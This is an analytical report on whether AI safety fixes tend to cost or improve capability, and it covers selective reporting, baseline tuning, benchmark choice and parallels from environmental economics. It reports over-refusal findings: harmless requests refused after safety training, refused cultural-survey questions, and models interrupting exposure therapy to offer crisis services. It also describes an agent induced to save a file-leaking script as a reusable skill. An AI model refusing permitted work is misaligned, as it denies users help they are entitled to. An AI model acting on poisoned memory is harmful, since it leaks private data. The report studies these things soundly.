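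How much the correlation misleads depends on the company's rule. If the company instead adopted only changes that improved both safety and capability, every adopted change would be a joint gain, but the correlation between safety and capability gains among those changes would still be 0. The count of joint gains is too high under either rule, but the false conflict appears only when the company lets a large benefit of one kind make up for a loss of the other.

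### What researchers say about the filters

The reporting chances in these examples are invented, so it matters whether real filters favour joint gains. Researchers who develop safety methods often assume that the adoption filter does. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) write in *Alignment Pretraining* that safety techniques are "more likely to be implemented when they incur a low safety tax". They count both lost capability and the difficulty of implementing a technique as part of that tax.

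Their own technique is an example. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and for some of them, about 1% of the training text was invented documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They then gave the models scenarios with one safe and one unsafe action. Adding the documents reduced the share of unsafe choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents. After all the models received the same further training, those trained on the added documents averaged 2 to 4 percentage points lower than the ordinary model on seven capability tests.

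Tice and colleagues call this a minimal tax and argue that it shouldn't deter developers. With a margin of one point, though, their method counts as a trade-off fix, and they published it. They couldn't afford to repeat the training runs, so nobody knows how much of the drop was due to chance.

Tice and colleagues reported all seven scores, but reporting only some of them could have given a different impression. In the version that added the documents only late in training, the score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 35% to 37%, while the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 58%. A company that quoted only the mathematics score could have presented the same model as a gain in both safety and capability.

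They offer the remark about adoption as advice, saying that people who develop safety techniques should try to fit them into developers' existing training methods. If researchers follow this advice, the adoption filter will influence which fixes they try. Unlike in World A, this would raise the true odds of a joint gain among attempted fixes. A high joint-gain rate would then accurately describe what people tried, but it would be a poor guide to ideas with greater drawbacks that nobody pursued.

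Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe the same incentive as a danger. One of their seven general conditions under which safety techniques can fail is that developers are unwilling or unable to bear the safety tax. A higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to go ahead unsafely. Their extreme example is a proposal to build only AI systems as capable as those of 2010, which would prevent catastrophes but would be ignored by many developers. They note that RLHF, by contrast, has only a moderate safety tax and has become a default part of training.

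Tice and colleagues and Dung and Mai agree on the direction of the filter but don't measure its strength. Neither paper counts how many capability-reducing fixes companies rejected. Companies accept some capability losses, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, so b is not zero. Everything in the two papers would fit an adoption filter that favoured joint gains by 2 to 1 or by 20 to 1.

The closest parallel on disclosure comes from social media. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) discusses a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts at once. Facebook has had trouble with hate speech since it began, so it has probably tried many remedies, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published research by the company on one that did nothing or made matters worse.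 Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the bans were Facebook's first attempt or the first that seemed to work, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the second is more likely.

They also doubt the result itself. Facebook acted after hate speech had risen during protests in 2020, and hate speech later declined on all platforms, so almost anything the company did at the peak could have looked effective. This resembles the noise example, except that an unusually bad period produced the apparent improvement.

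A company can also use different standards of proof for good and bad news. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta, Facebook's owner, used a looser threshold than usual, a p-value below 0.1, when it reported that its platform improved people's well-being. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. In later studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election, Meta's researchers and their outside collaborators corrected for the number of comparisons. One result, a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, had a p-value of 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so the researchers treated it as not significant. It would have counted as significant under the threshold Meta used for well-being. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, but if researchers do it only for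 harms, benefits will be easier to report.

This evidence is about social media companies, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues are arguing against industry influence. Evidence that AI companies disclose selectively is often more about incidents than fixes. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI browsing assistant, which threatened some users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft never published a report on what happened. Such a report could have listed the remedies Microsoft tried and how each affected the product.

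Some reporting may also favour bad news. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how people test language models for safety, says that academics like to publish new attacks that work, while developers may emphasise the defences they tested and leave out attacks they never ran. It concludes that neither kind of publication gives a full and unbiased account. But the survey also lists losses of ordinary performance among the results that may stay unpublished, and leaving these out would make safety fixes seem less harmful to performance than they are.

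### The same dispute about environmental rules

Economists had a very similar argument about pollution in 1995. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued that well-designed environmental rules can push companies into innovations that repay some or all of the cost of the rules. They were disputing the usual assumption that such rules cost companies money, because a company would already have made any profitable change. They called the savings innovation offsets. When an offset exceeds the cost, the company pollutes less and makes more money, which is the counterpart of a joint gain.

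They supported this with three cases. Raytheon, an electronics and defence company, had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with ozone-damaging chemicals. Its scientists first thought this impossible, but the replacement improved average product quality and cost less to use. When rules forced Dow Chemical to close some wastewater ponds, it redesigned a process for $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year. At a Ciba-Geigy dye plant, two changes raised output from the same materials by 40% and saved $740,000 a year, though the plant later closed.

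Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, answered that such offsets were special cases and tiny compared with what companies spent on pollution control. They also objected to the choice of cases. The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the exchange, *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, quotes them as writing that with hundreds of thousands of American firms subject to environmental rules, "it would be hard not to find instances" in which a firm seemed to benefit. If 200,000 firms faced such rules and one in a thousand came out ahead, there would be 200 success stories to choose from.

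Palmer and colleagues also reported that officials at Dow and three of the other firms in Porter and van der Linde's paper described environmental protection as a significant net cost. This is consistent with the story about the ponds, because one project at Dow can save millions while the company's environmental work as a whole loses money. The same could be true of an AI company. If each joint gain in World A adds one point of capability and each trade-off fix removes one, the 100 fixes together reduce capability by 30 points, but the published ones show a net gain of 10.

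Palmer and colleagues cited a government estimate that national spending on pollution control was $102 billion in 1992, against offsets of less than $2 billion. This was a better kind of evidence than a list of cases because it was meant to cover everyone.

Porter and van der Linde had a better argument than this may suggest. They admitted in a footnote that even a long list of examples doesn't prove that companies can always innovate, and can't replace careful testing across many industries. They relied on case studies because nobody yet had a good way to measure all the benefits. They added that no opposing set of case studies showed offsets to be unlikely. That point is weak if companies and researchers seldom write up projects that only cost money, because the opposing studies would then be missing whichever side was right.

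They also had broader data, which is harder to dismiss than a few favourite examples. The environmental research group INFORM had studied 29 chemical plants and found 181 activities that reduced waste at its source. Only one had raised costs overall. Of the 70 for which INFORM could document a change in yield (the amount of product obtained from the materials), 68 had increased it.

They still don't give the rate for all responses to environmental rules. A plant that considered a change and rejected it as too expensive would probably not appear among the 181 activities. The study also looked only at preventing waste, and Porter and van der Linde describe the alternative, treating pollution after it has formed, as inherently costly. The yield figure leaves out 111 activities for which INFORM had no documented change. If none of those raised yield, the share that did would be 38% of all 181,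 compared with 97% of the other 70.

Porter and van der Linde also explained why offsets should be common. Pollution is often wasted material, so a factory that pollutes less may be using its materials better. Companies also have limited attention, so they overlook profitable changes. They cited a voluntary programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency advised firms on saving electricity. Nearly 80% of the lighting upgrades that firms reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the firms made them only after joining. The firms volunteered and reported their own projects, so this isn't a random sample either, but it shows that companies can miss easy savings.

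Porter and van der Linde's strongest reply was that the evidence on the other side was biased too. Early estimates of a rule's cost often come from companies that oppose it, and they tend to leave out any savings from finding cheaper ways to comply. One study found that the pulp and paper industry had predicted costs of $16.40 a ton, but the actual costs were $4.00 to $5.50. Analysts had expected permits to emit sulphur dioxide to cost $300 to $600 a ton or more in the first phase of a trading scheme, but the price was $170 to $250. Porter and van der Linde also complained that statistical studies recorded the obvious costs and left out benefits that were harder to measure. The $2 billion estimate of offsets may leave out such benefits too, although they would have to be enormous to close a gap of $100 billion.

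Later researchers collected estimates from many studies instead of arguing from chosen companies. Cohen and Tubb (2018) combined 103 publications with more than 2,000 estimates of how environmental rules affect productivity or competitiveness. The estimates varied widely in direction and statistical significance. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied a narrower question in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, combining 58 papers, and found that environmental rules generally increase green innovation. That supports part of Porter and van der Linde's view, but a company that invents a cleaner process because of a rule can still be worse off than it would have been without the rule.

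## The view that research papers also exaggerate the cost of safety

Porter and van der Linde complained that companies opposed to environmental rules overestimated what the rules would cost. Some AI researchers also have a reason to overestimate how much safety fixes reduce capability, even though they want models to be safer. A paper that offers a way to avoid the alignment tax is more interesting if the tax is large. Researchers usually compare their own method with older ones, and the new method looks best when the older ones lose a lot of capability and it loses none. If this affects what they publish, the research literature will contain too many safety fixes that reduce capability, which is the opposite of the error that companies would introduce if the selection view is right.

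*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. It presents a method for models that take images as well as text. A small detector reads the model's internal state at each step of an answer and estimates whether the answer is about to become unsafe. If so, the detector switches on a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small set of extra weights that can be trained without changing the original model. The LoRA steers the answer towards a refusal and switches off after eight steps without another warning. The rest of the time the original model runs unchanged, so there is little reason for it to get worse at ordinary tasks.

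SafeRI raised the average safety score of a model called Qwen3.5-9B from 86.56 to 88.88 and barely changed its average general score, which went from 67.85 to 67.64. Ma and colleagues also tried leaving the LoRA on all the time, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Both alternatives made the model about as safe as SafeRI did, but the general score fell to 60.44 with the LoRA always on and to 44.95 with DPO. In this paper, making the model similarly safe therefore lowered the general score by about 0.2, 7 or 23 points, depending on the method.

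### The pattern in five papers

Four other papers propose fixes for the same problem. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) removes the part of each safety update that would change how the model handles general problems. If W stands for a layer's weights and K for the inputs it receives from general problems, its output is WK. The method restricts the update Δ so that ΔK = 0, so (W + Δ)K = WK and the output on those inputs stays the same. In practice, it can only do this approximately, using a sample of 1,000 problems.

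*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang et al., 2026) attributes the safety tax to safety examples written by other models, which pull a model away from its own way of reasoning. Its method has the model rephrase the examples before training on them. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) goes further and has the model write its own safe answers after being told that a request is harmful. One of its baselines is *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu et al., 2025), a set of 1,000 safety examples built with the help of a larger model. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) uses reinforcement learning and removes the part of a safety update that conflicts with an update for reasoning.

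The table compares each paper's proposed method with the baseline that had the highest safety score, using one model with 7 to 9 billion parameters from each paper. Each cell gives capability first and safety second, and higher is better for both. For Niu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, the safety figure is 100 minus the average rate of bad answers.

| Paper and model | Before | Proposed method | Safest baseline |
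|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | 67.9 / 86.6 | 67.6 / 88.9 | 60.4 / 89.4 (LoRA always on) |
| Niu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9 / 89.3 | 59.1 / 96.8 | 42.5 / 96.2 (W-DOOR) |
| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | 57.8 / 38.3 | 48.7 / 96.3 | 18.5 / 99.5 (plain fine-tuning) |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 76.1 / 80.4 | 78.4 / 95.5 | 78.6 / 84.6 (STAR-1) |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 65.5 / 44.0 | 64.8 / 92.8 | 62.1 / 83.5 (PPO) |

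These papers were hand-picked because each proposes a remedy and reports both scores for its own method and competing ones. They can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. The tests differ from paper to paper, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

In four of the five rows, the safest baseline loses more than three points of capability, while only one of the proposed methods loses more than one point. The exception is Lee and colleagues' result on Qwen3-8B, where all five baselines improved reasoning, four of them by more than the proposed method did. Their method's advantage there was safety. On the smallest model they tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, all five baselines made reasoning worse.

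Choosing a different baseline can also make the capability loss disappear. Niu and colleagues tested eight baselines on Qwen2.5-7B, and only two lowered the average rate of harmful answers. W-DOOR, the one in the table, lost 16 points of capability. The other, BFPO, gained 0.3 points, slightly more than the proposed method did. However, BFPO left the model less safe than W-DOOR did.

### Why the baselines do worse

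The most innocent explanation is that the new methods are better. Niu and colleagues have some good evidence for this, because they also ran their training without the restriction on updates. The model became safe but lost much of its general ability. A standard penalty for drifting from the original model preserved that ability but gave up much of the safety. The restricted version did well on both safety and general ability.

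Results from two teams support Xie and colleagues' explanation. In Xie and colleagues' experiment with 600 safety examples, accuracy on reasoning problems was 29.0% when the model had rephrased none of the examples and 66.4% when it had rephrased all of them. Lee and colleagues found that training one small model on safety answers written by another of similar size lowered its reasoning score by 22.6 points. Safety examples from a different model can therefore badly damage reasoning, so a method that avoids them may be a real advance.

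But researchers may also put less work into tuning the baselines. Anyone training a model has to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. Niu and colleagues ran most of their baselines with the default settings from the original developers' code. This is a reasonable rule, and it stops researchers from sabotaging a rival, but defaults that suited one model may not suit another. Six of the eight baselines failed to make Qwen2.5-7B safer on average, which suggests that some of them were running under poor conditions. (One of the six was training for helpfulness, so its failure is no surprise.)

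DPO also appears to reduce capability much less in Niu and colleagues' paper than in SafeRI. Training with DPO on safety labels lowered Qwen2.5-7B's capability by about 0.4 points without making it safer. It made Llama3-8B safer but lowered its capability by 4.7 points. The 23-point loss that Ma and colleagues report came from a different model and different tests, so it could be correct. But they list the training settings for both stages of their own method and none for DPO, which makes the number hard to interpret.

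In their other comparison, they trained the LoRA to rescue answers that were about to become unsafe, then measured what happened when it stayed on for every answer. That is a fair way to show that the detector is useful, but a poor estimate of how much capability an always-on safety method must lose, because anyone designing one would probably train it on ordinary requests too.

A comparison can also be unfair when both methods use the same settings. Xie and colleagues used the same settings for both, but their learning rate was five times the one Wang and colleagues had used for STAR-1. They also report that ten examples were enough to raise the average safety score from 38.3 to 89.3 with one data set and to 98.2 with STAR-1. They found that reasoning got worse as they added more examples, so a developer who cared about reasoning could have stopped well before the 1,000 used in the main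 comparison.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, show that the loss in reasoning depends heavily on the training procedure. They trained three other reasoning models on the same set of harmful requests and refusals that had lowered the score of Xie and colleagues' model by 39 points. Changing all the weights made the models safer but worse at reasoning. Using LoRA instead made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level, sometimes slightly better. LoRA was already well known by then, so a careful developer did not have to accept the heavy loss from changing all the weights.

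Xue and Mirzasoleiman are also promoting a fix, and it failed to give a good balance between safety and capability on a small model without reasoning training. But their finding fits with the results of Lee and colleagues, who used LoRA for every method and found mostly losses of a few points or less.

A LoRA can also be set up badly. When Xie and colleagues used a memory-saving version of it, the refusal examples left the model's scores on all three main safety tests unchanged, while the rephrased examples raised the average from 38.3 to 98.7. Ordinary refusal examples worked under this kind of training for Xue and Mirzasoleiman, so Xie and colleagues' settings probably didn't suit them.

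The least innocent explanation is that researchers choose their own method's settings after seeing the results. Ma and colleagues disclose that they did this. They tried several thresholds for the detector and kept the one that did best on five benchmarks, all of which appear in their main results. They also tried keeping the LoRA on for 4, 8 or 12 steps. With 8 steps, the setting they chose, the model became safer and its general score fell by only 0.21 points. With 4 steps the score fell by 2.85 points, to 65.00, and with 12 steps the model was no safer than before.

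Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's score varies randomly with its settings, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers try ten settings for their own method, report the best and run the baseline once, their method will look about 3.1 points better on average. That advantage is larger than the 2.7-point gap between Sun, Liu and colleagues' method and their safest baseline, but far too small to explain a gap of 20 or 30 points. A gap that large requires either a real difference between the methods or a serious problem with the baseline.

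### How to tell these causes apart

The three explanations predict different results on retesting. If the new method is better, it should keep its lead after someone tunes the baselines just as thoroughly. If the baselines were poorly tuned, that tuning should raise their scores and shrink the gap. If the researchers picked settings that scored well by chance, the new method's score should fall on tests they didn't use to choose those settings, which would also shrink the gap.

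To check for exaggeration, researchers could give every method the same number of trials, choose the settings on one group of tests and report the results on another. They should also publish the trials that went badly. An easier precaution is to repeat a baseline's original experiment before trying the baseline on a new model. If it can't match its published score, the researchers have probably set it up wrongly.

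It also helps to compare methods at the same level of safety, because a model with more safety training may be both safer and less capable. Xue and Mirzasoleiman saved each model after every pass through the data and plotted safety against reasoning for every saved version. Readers can see from the plot whether stopping the baseline earlier would have given a better balance, which they couldn't tell from the final scores alone.

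### The costs of the new methods

The same papers can understate how much their own methods reduce capability. Sun, Liu and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax, and the 7-billion-parameter model's average capability score fell by only 0.7 points. But its score on one programming benchmark fell from 39.76 to 33.73. The average fell much less because it covers five tests, and scores on three of them rose slightly.

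Over-refusal also rose sharply, from an average of 4.67% of harmless test requests before the training to 47.67% after it. Sun, Liu and colleagues report this openly and offer a version with extra training that lowers the rate to 22.33% but is slightly less safe. The safety scores in their main comparison match the version without the extra training, so a reader who looked only at that comparison would see a very safe model that had lost almost nothing.

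On 20 harmful requests, SafeRI increased the average response time from 7.5 to 8.9 seconds, or about 19%, even though the answers were shorter. This slowdown is part of the alignment tax under the broad definition, but it doesn't affect the general score.

### When restraint is good publicity

Companies may also have a reason to publicise what safety costs them. Outsiders learn little about a company from a safety measure that costs nothing, because a careless competitor would adopt it too. Giving up sales is better evidence that a company takes safety seriously. A company that wants regulators to trust it, or wants to sell to hospitals and banks, might therefore gain from a well-publicised sacrifice such as OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It would also have a reason to exaggerate the sacrifice, or to describe an ordinary commercial decision as restraint.

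This is plausible, but it is an argument from incentives, and no measurements support it. It also applies better to delays than to lost capability. Announcing a delay can make a company look responsible and its model look powerful, while announcing that a safety fix made the model worse at mathematics mostly helps competitors. The incentive to advertise restraint may therefore do little to make companies report ordinary fixes that reduce capability.

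Even a fairly strong effect might not reverse the bias. In World A, the hypothetical example with 20 joint gains and 50 trade-off fixes, developers reported 60% of the joint gains and 4% of the trade-offs. If the appeal of looking responsible raised the reporting rate for trade-offs to 20%, the record would contain 12 joint gains and 10 trade-offs. Joint gains would still look more common than trade-offs, although they are much rarer. The record would make joint gains look rarer relative to trade-offs than they are only if developers were more likely to report a trade-off than a joint gain.

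### Which way the bias runs

One way to look for exaggeration in research papers is to compare the capability loss reported in the paper that proposed a method with the losses reported in rival papers. If rivals exaggerate, they should report larger losses. *STAR-1* is useful for this comparison because several teams tested its data on the same 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues, who created the data, reported that it lowered the model's average reasoning score by 3.0 points.

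Lee and colleagues found a loss of 1.0 point; Sun, Liu and colleagues found a loss of 4.0; and Jia and colleagues, in the experiments described earlier, found no change. The average loss is 1.7 points, which is less than Wang and colleagues themselves reported. The teams used different reasoning tests, so differences of a point or two don't mean much, but these results show no sign of a general habit of making STAR-1 look bad.

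Xie and colleagues got a very different result with the same data, a loss of 17.1 points, though they started from another model and used the higher learning rate. They found an even larger loss with the data from *R1-ACT* (2025), which proposed another way to train reasoning models to be safe and reported that it preserved reasoning in models of four sizes. On s1.1-7B, that data reduced the average reasoning score from 57.8 to 21.1. Both reports could be accurate, since the models and settings differed, but someone who read only one would think the method either left reasoning intact or severely damaged it.

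A reader counting cases would find the same number of joint gains among the proposed methods as among the safest baselines, but more trade-offs among the baselines. If capability changes within one point count as no change, the five proposed methods in the table include one joint gain, three fixes that leave capability about the same and one trade-off. The five safest baselines include one joint gain and four trade-offs.

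The 80% figure is too high if the baselines did badly because of poor tuning, and the 20% figure is too low if the new methods did well because of favourable settings or missing costs. Both could be true, so combining the two groups wouldn't necessarily cancel the errors. To find out whether the literature overstates or understates the cost of safety overall, someone would have to rerun the old and new methods with equal tuning and compare the results with the published ones.

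## The view that the frequency depends on how safety and capability are measured

On this view, there is no single rate at which safety fixes also improve capability until someone chooses a test for each, and reasonable choices can give very different rates. Some safety tests partly measure capability, so a change that only makes a model more capable can raise both scores and be counted as a joint gain. People would still disagree about what to measure even if every method were rerun with equal tuning.

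### Safety tests that partly measure capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely common safety benchmarks tracked capability. The title is their term for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. They studied 27 base models, which had gone through only the main stage of training, and 26 chat models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions.

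They first gave each model a single capability score. They took 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and rescaled the results so that each benchmark had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise, a benchmark with widely spread scores would have counted for more. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most:

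C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here C is a model's capability score, z₁ to z₁₂ are its rescaled benchmark results, and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights. The weights are the same for every model, and their squares add up to 1. C captured 78.3% of the variation in results among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. A single score can capture this much because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

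Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test and calculated the rank correlation, which measures how well the two orders agree. They scored every safety test so that higher meant safer. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Safety test | What a high score means | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
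| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low, and they found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability. The choice of benchmark therefore affects the joint-gain rate. If two of the chat models are picked at random and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the model with the better ETHICS score will also be the more capable one about 81% of the time, compared with only about 26% for the model with the better sycophancy score.

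Even two measures of the same property can disagree. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. Suppose a model is 70% sure of every answer and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If more training makes it 90% sure and right 90% of the time, its calibration is still perfect, but its Brier score improves to 0.09. Among chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

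The same test can also be used to measure either safety or capability. OpenAI's experiment with 5% trait data used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to measure capability. But GPQA's creators hoped it would help researchers learn to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, so Ren and colleagues examined it as a safety benchmark and found a correlation of 0.78 with capability. Anyone who accepted GPQA as a measure of safety could count OpenAI's 4.7-point gain as an improvement in both safety and capability.

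These correlations compare different models, whereas a safety fix changes one model, so they don't show that any particular joint gain is false. If a model repeats fewer myths because it knows more, the improvement is still real, but it is harder to decide how much of the safety gain is due to the fix. Suppose ordinary training that raises capability by one point also raises a safety score by four. If a fix raises capability by one point and safety by five, only one point of the safety gain is beyond what ordinary training would have produced with the same capability gain.

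The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, but a newer audit found the same sensitivity to scoring. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, tests how well a model identifies unsafe behavior in records of what AI agents did. Its official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. F1 had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the share of harmless records that the model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16.

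F1 can also reward a model that makes no judgement. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" identifies all of the unsafe records and is correct 52.7% of the time. Its F1 score is (2 × 0.527 × 1) ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results. Training any of those five to always answer "unsafe" would therefore count as a safety improvement.

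### Harmless because it cannot act

Safety tests can also reward a model for being incapable. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, give the example of an agent that operates a phone. A user asks it to download a song, and a page appears that requires a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before subscribing. An agent that can't make sense of the page might tap somewhere irrelevant and spend no money, so a test that measures only harm would rate it as highly as an agent that asked.

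To separate these cases, the researchers collected 700 risky moments from more than 130 apps and recorded whether each of eight agents took the safe action, took the unsafe action or did nothing useful. They also calculated conditional safety, which is the share of safe actions among the cases where the agent did something relevant. Here is how the measures would compare two imaginary agents over 100 risky moments:

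| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions | 14 | 56 |
| Unsafe actions | 6 | 24 |
| Nothing useful | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless outcomes | 94% | 76% |
| Safe-action rate | 14% | 56% |
| Conditional safety | 70% | 70% |

If a developer replaces the weak agent with the strong one, safety gets worse when measured by the count of harmless outcomes, improves when measured by the safe-action rate, and stays the same when measured by conditional safety.

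The researchers produced a similar effect by removing the agents' view of the screen in 200 of the cases. Unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but only because the agents did nothing useful 77.0% of the time, up from 35.3%. Conditional safety, calculated from these averages, rose only from about 80% to 82%. Someone who counted only unsafe actions could call this a successful safety fix.

Across the eight agents, success at ordinary phone tasks had a correlation of 0.906 with how often an agent did anything relevant at a risky moment, but only 0.239 with conditional safety. Tang and colleagues point out that the first measure counts unsafe actions as well as safe ones, so the higher correlation is not a safety result. They conclude from the lower correlation that general capability doesn't reliably predict safe choices.

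That conclusion depends heavily on one agent. AutoGLM did far worse than the others at ordinary tasks, and its conditional safety of 66.7% comes from the 28.5% of cases in which it did anything relevant. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores, with and without AutoGLM, gives these results:

| Measure at risky moments | Correlation with ordinary performance, all eight agents | Without AutoGLM |
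|---|---|---|
| Any relevant action | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Safe-action rate | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Harmless outcomes | −0.01 | 0.70 |
| Conditional safety | 0.24 | 0.71 |

Without AutoGLM, the agents that were better at ordinary tasks also tended to be safer by every measure. The choice of measure mattered in this study mainly because of AutoGLM, which could hardly act.

With so few agents, either set of correlations could also be due to chance. When Wang, Han and colleagues had tested seven models, two safety measures had a correlation of −0.64, an apparent conflict, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

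### Which tasks count as capability

The choice of capability test can change a verdict just as much. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save procedures from past work as "skills" for later use. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save the script as the standard project setup. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent leaks the files again.

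Their remedy, SafeEvolve, checks each new skill for unsafe steps and deletes or narrows them. It also retires skills that have led to harm. The researchers tried it on one agent with two different methods of saving skills. They measured useful work both while the agent was still learning and in a later session, when it had only its saved skills to draw on. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of the field, set the results side by side:

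| Measure | Without SafeEvolve | With SafeEvolve | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the later session | 21.33% | 4.00% | −17.3 |
| Harmless tasks completed while learning | 58.44% | 58.00% | −0.4 |
| Harmless tasks completed in the later session | 53.33% | 40.67% | −12.7 |

With a margin of one point, SafeEvolve leaves capability unchanged if it is measured on the immediate work, but is a trade-off fix if it is measured on the later work. In 150 task attempts in the later session, the agents completed 61 tasks with SafeEvolve instead of 80, and caused harm 6 times instead of 32. Across all the harmless tasks combined, capability fell by about 3.5 points, which is a trade-off with a margin of one point and no real change with a margin of five.

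This is a capability loss, and later tasks are the better test of it because skills are saved to be reused. The abstract of *Practice Makes Unsafe* mentions only the 0.4 points for this version, although the paper explains that removing unsafe steps can also remove steps that later tasks need. A second version, which adopts a repaired skill only after checking that it still works on harmless tasks, cut later harm by 16.0 points and kept later usefulness within 1.3 points of the original, so most of the loss was avoidable.

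Refusals raise a different problem, because a model may still be able to answer a question that it refuses. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models about public attitudes in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They scored each answer by how close it was to the average answer in large opinion surveys. On 29 sensitive questions, about topics such as gender equality and religious tolerance, OLMo-32B refused more often at each training stage after the main one, but its accuracy on the questions it answered did not fall.

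| Training stage | Refusals | Accuracy when it answered | Accuracy with refusals scored as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers | 9.3% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Learning from preferences | 18.6% | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Between the first and last stages, accuracy rises by about 0.07 if refusals are excluded and falls by about 0.11 if they count as zero. The first measure can rise simply because the model has started refusing the questions it was most likely to get wrong. The second gives even a polite refusal the lowest possible score.

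The researchers also looked at which answer each model favoured when it refused. Across the models, these withheld answers were slightly closer to the surveys than the answers the models gave, at 0.718 compared with 0.690. They call this the "alignment veto", meaning that training blocks the answer without erasing the knowledge. A scientist studying what the model knows would therefore find little loss of capability. But a user who wanted an answer still doesn't get one, and that counts as a loss here because this report defines capability in terms of tasks that users or developers want done.

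It is less clear that safety improved. Reporting what people in Algeria told a pollster about gender equality is not obviously harmful, so many of these refusals may not have prevented any harm. They count as a safety gain only if the developer wanted the model to avoid such topics. The training stages also taught the model many things besides safety, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a safety fix.

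### When a safety behaviour does harm

In therapy, the same response can count as safe or harmful depending on who judges it. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, gave four models 250 invented scenes from prolonged exposure therapy, a treatment for trauma. The patient deliberately recalls a distressing memory and stays with it to learn that the distress is bearable. A therapist who cuts the exercise short to offer comfort can strengthen the avoidance the treatment is meant to end.

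The models often did this. One patient described sitting frozen in a car after a crash, and the recommended response was to ask how distressed the patient felt. Two models instead told the patient that they were safe and should focus on breathing, and one of the two also suggested contacting emergency services. In 274 cases, judges objected that a model had brought up crisis services during a controlled exercise.

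In this setting, the behaviour reduces both capability and safety, since the model does the therapy badly and may leave the patient worse off. The same behaviour might still score well on a general safety test, because someone who describes a crash to an ordinary chatbot may well need comfort or a phone number.

The judges, all AI models, disagreed in this way. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 gave the responses an average of 0.52 for therapeutic appropriateness, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave them 0.90. The researchers read through the disagreements and found that Opus recognised the therapy and penalised interruptions, while GPT-5.4 tended to judge the responses as ordinary supportive conversation. A fix that made models comfort people more could therefore count as a safety gain under GPT-5.4's scoring and a safety loss under Opus's.

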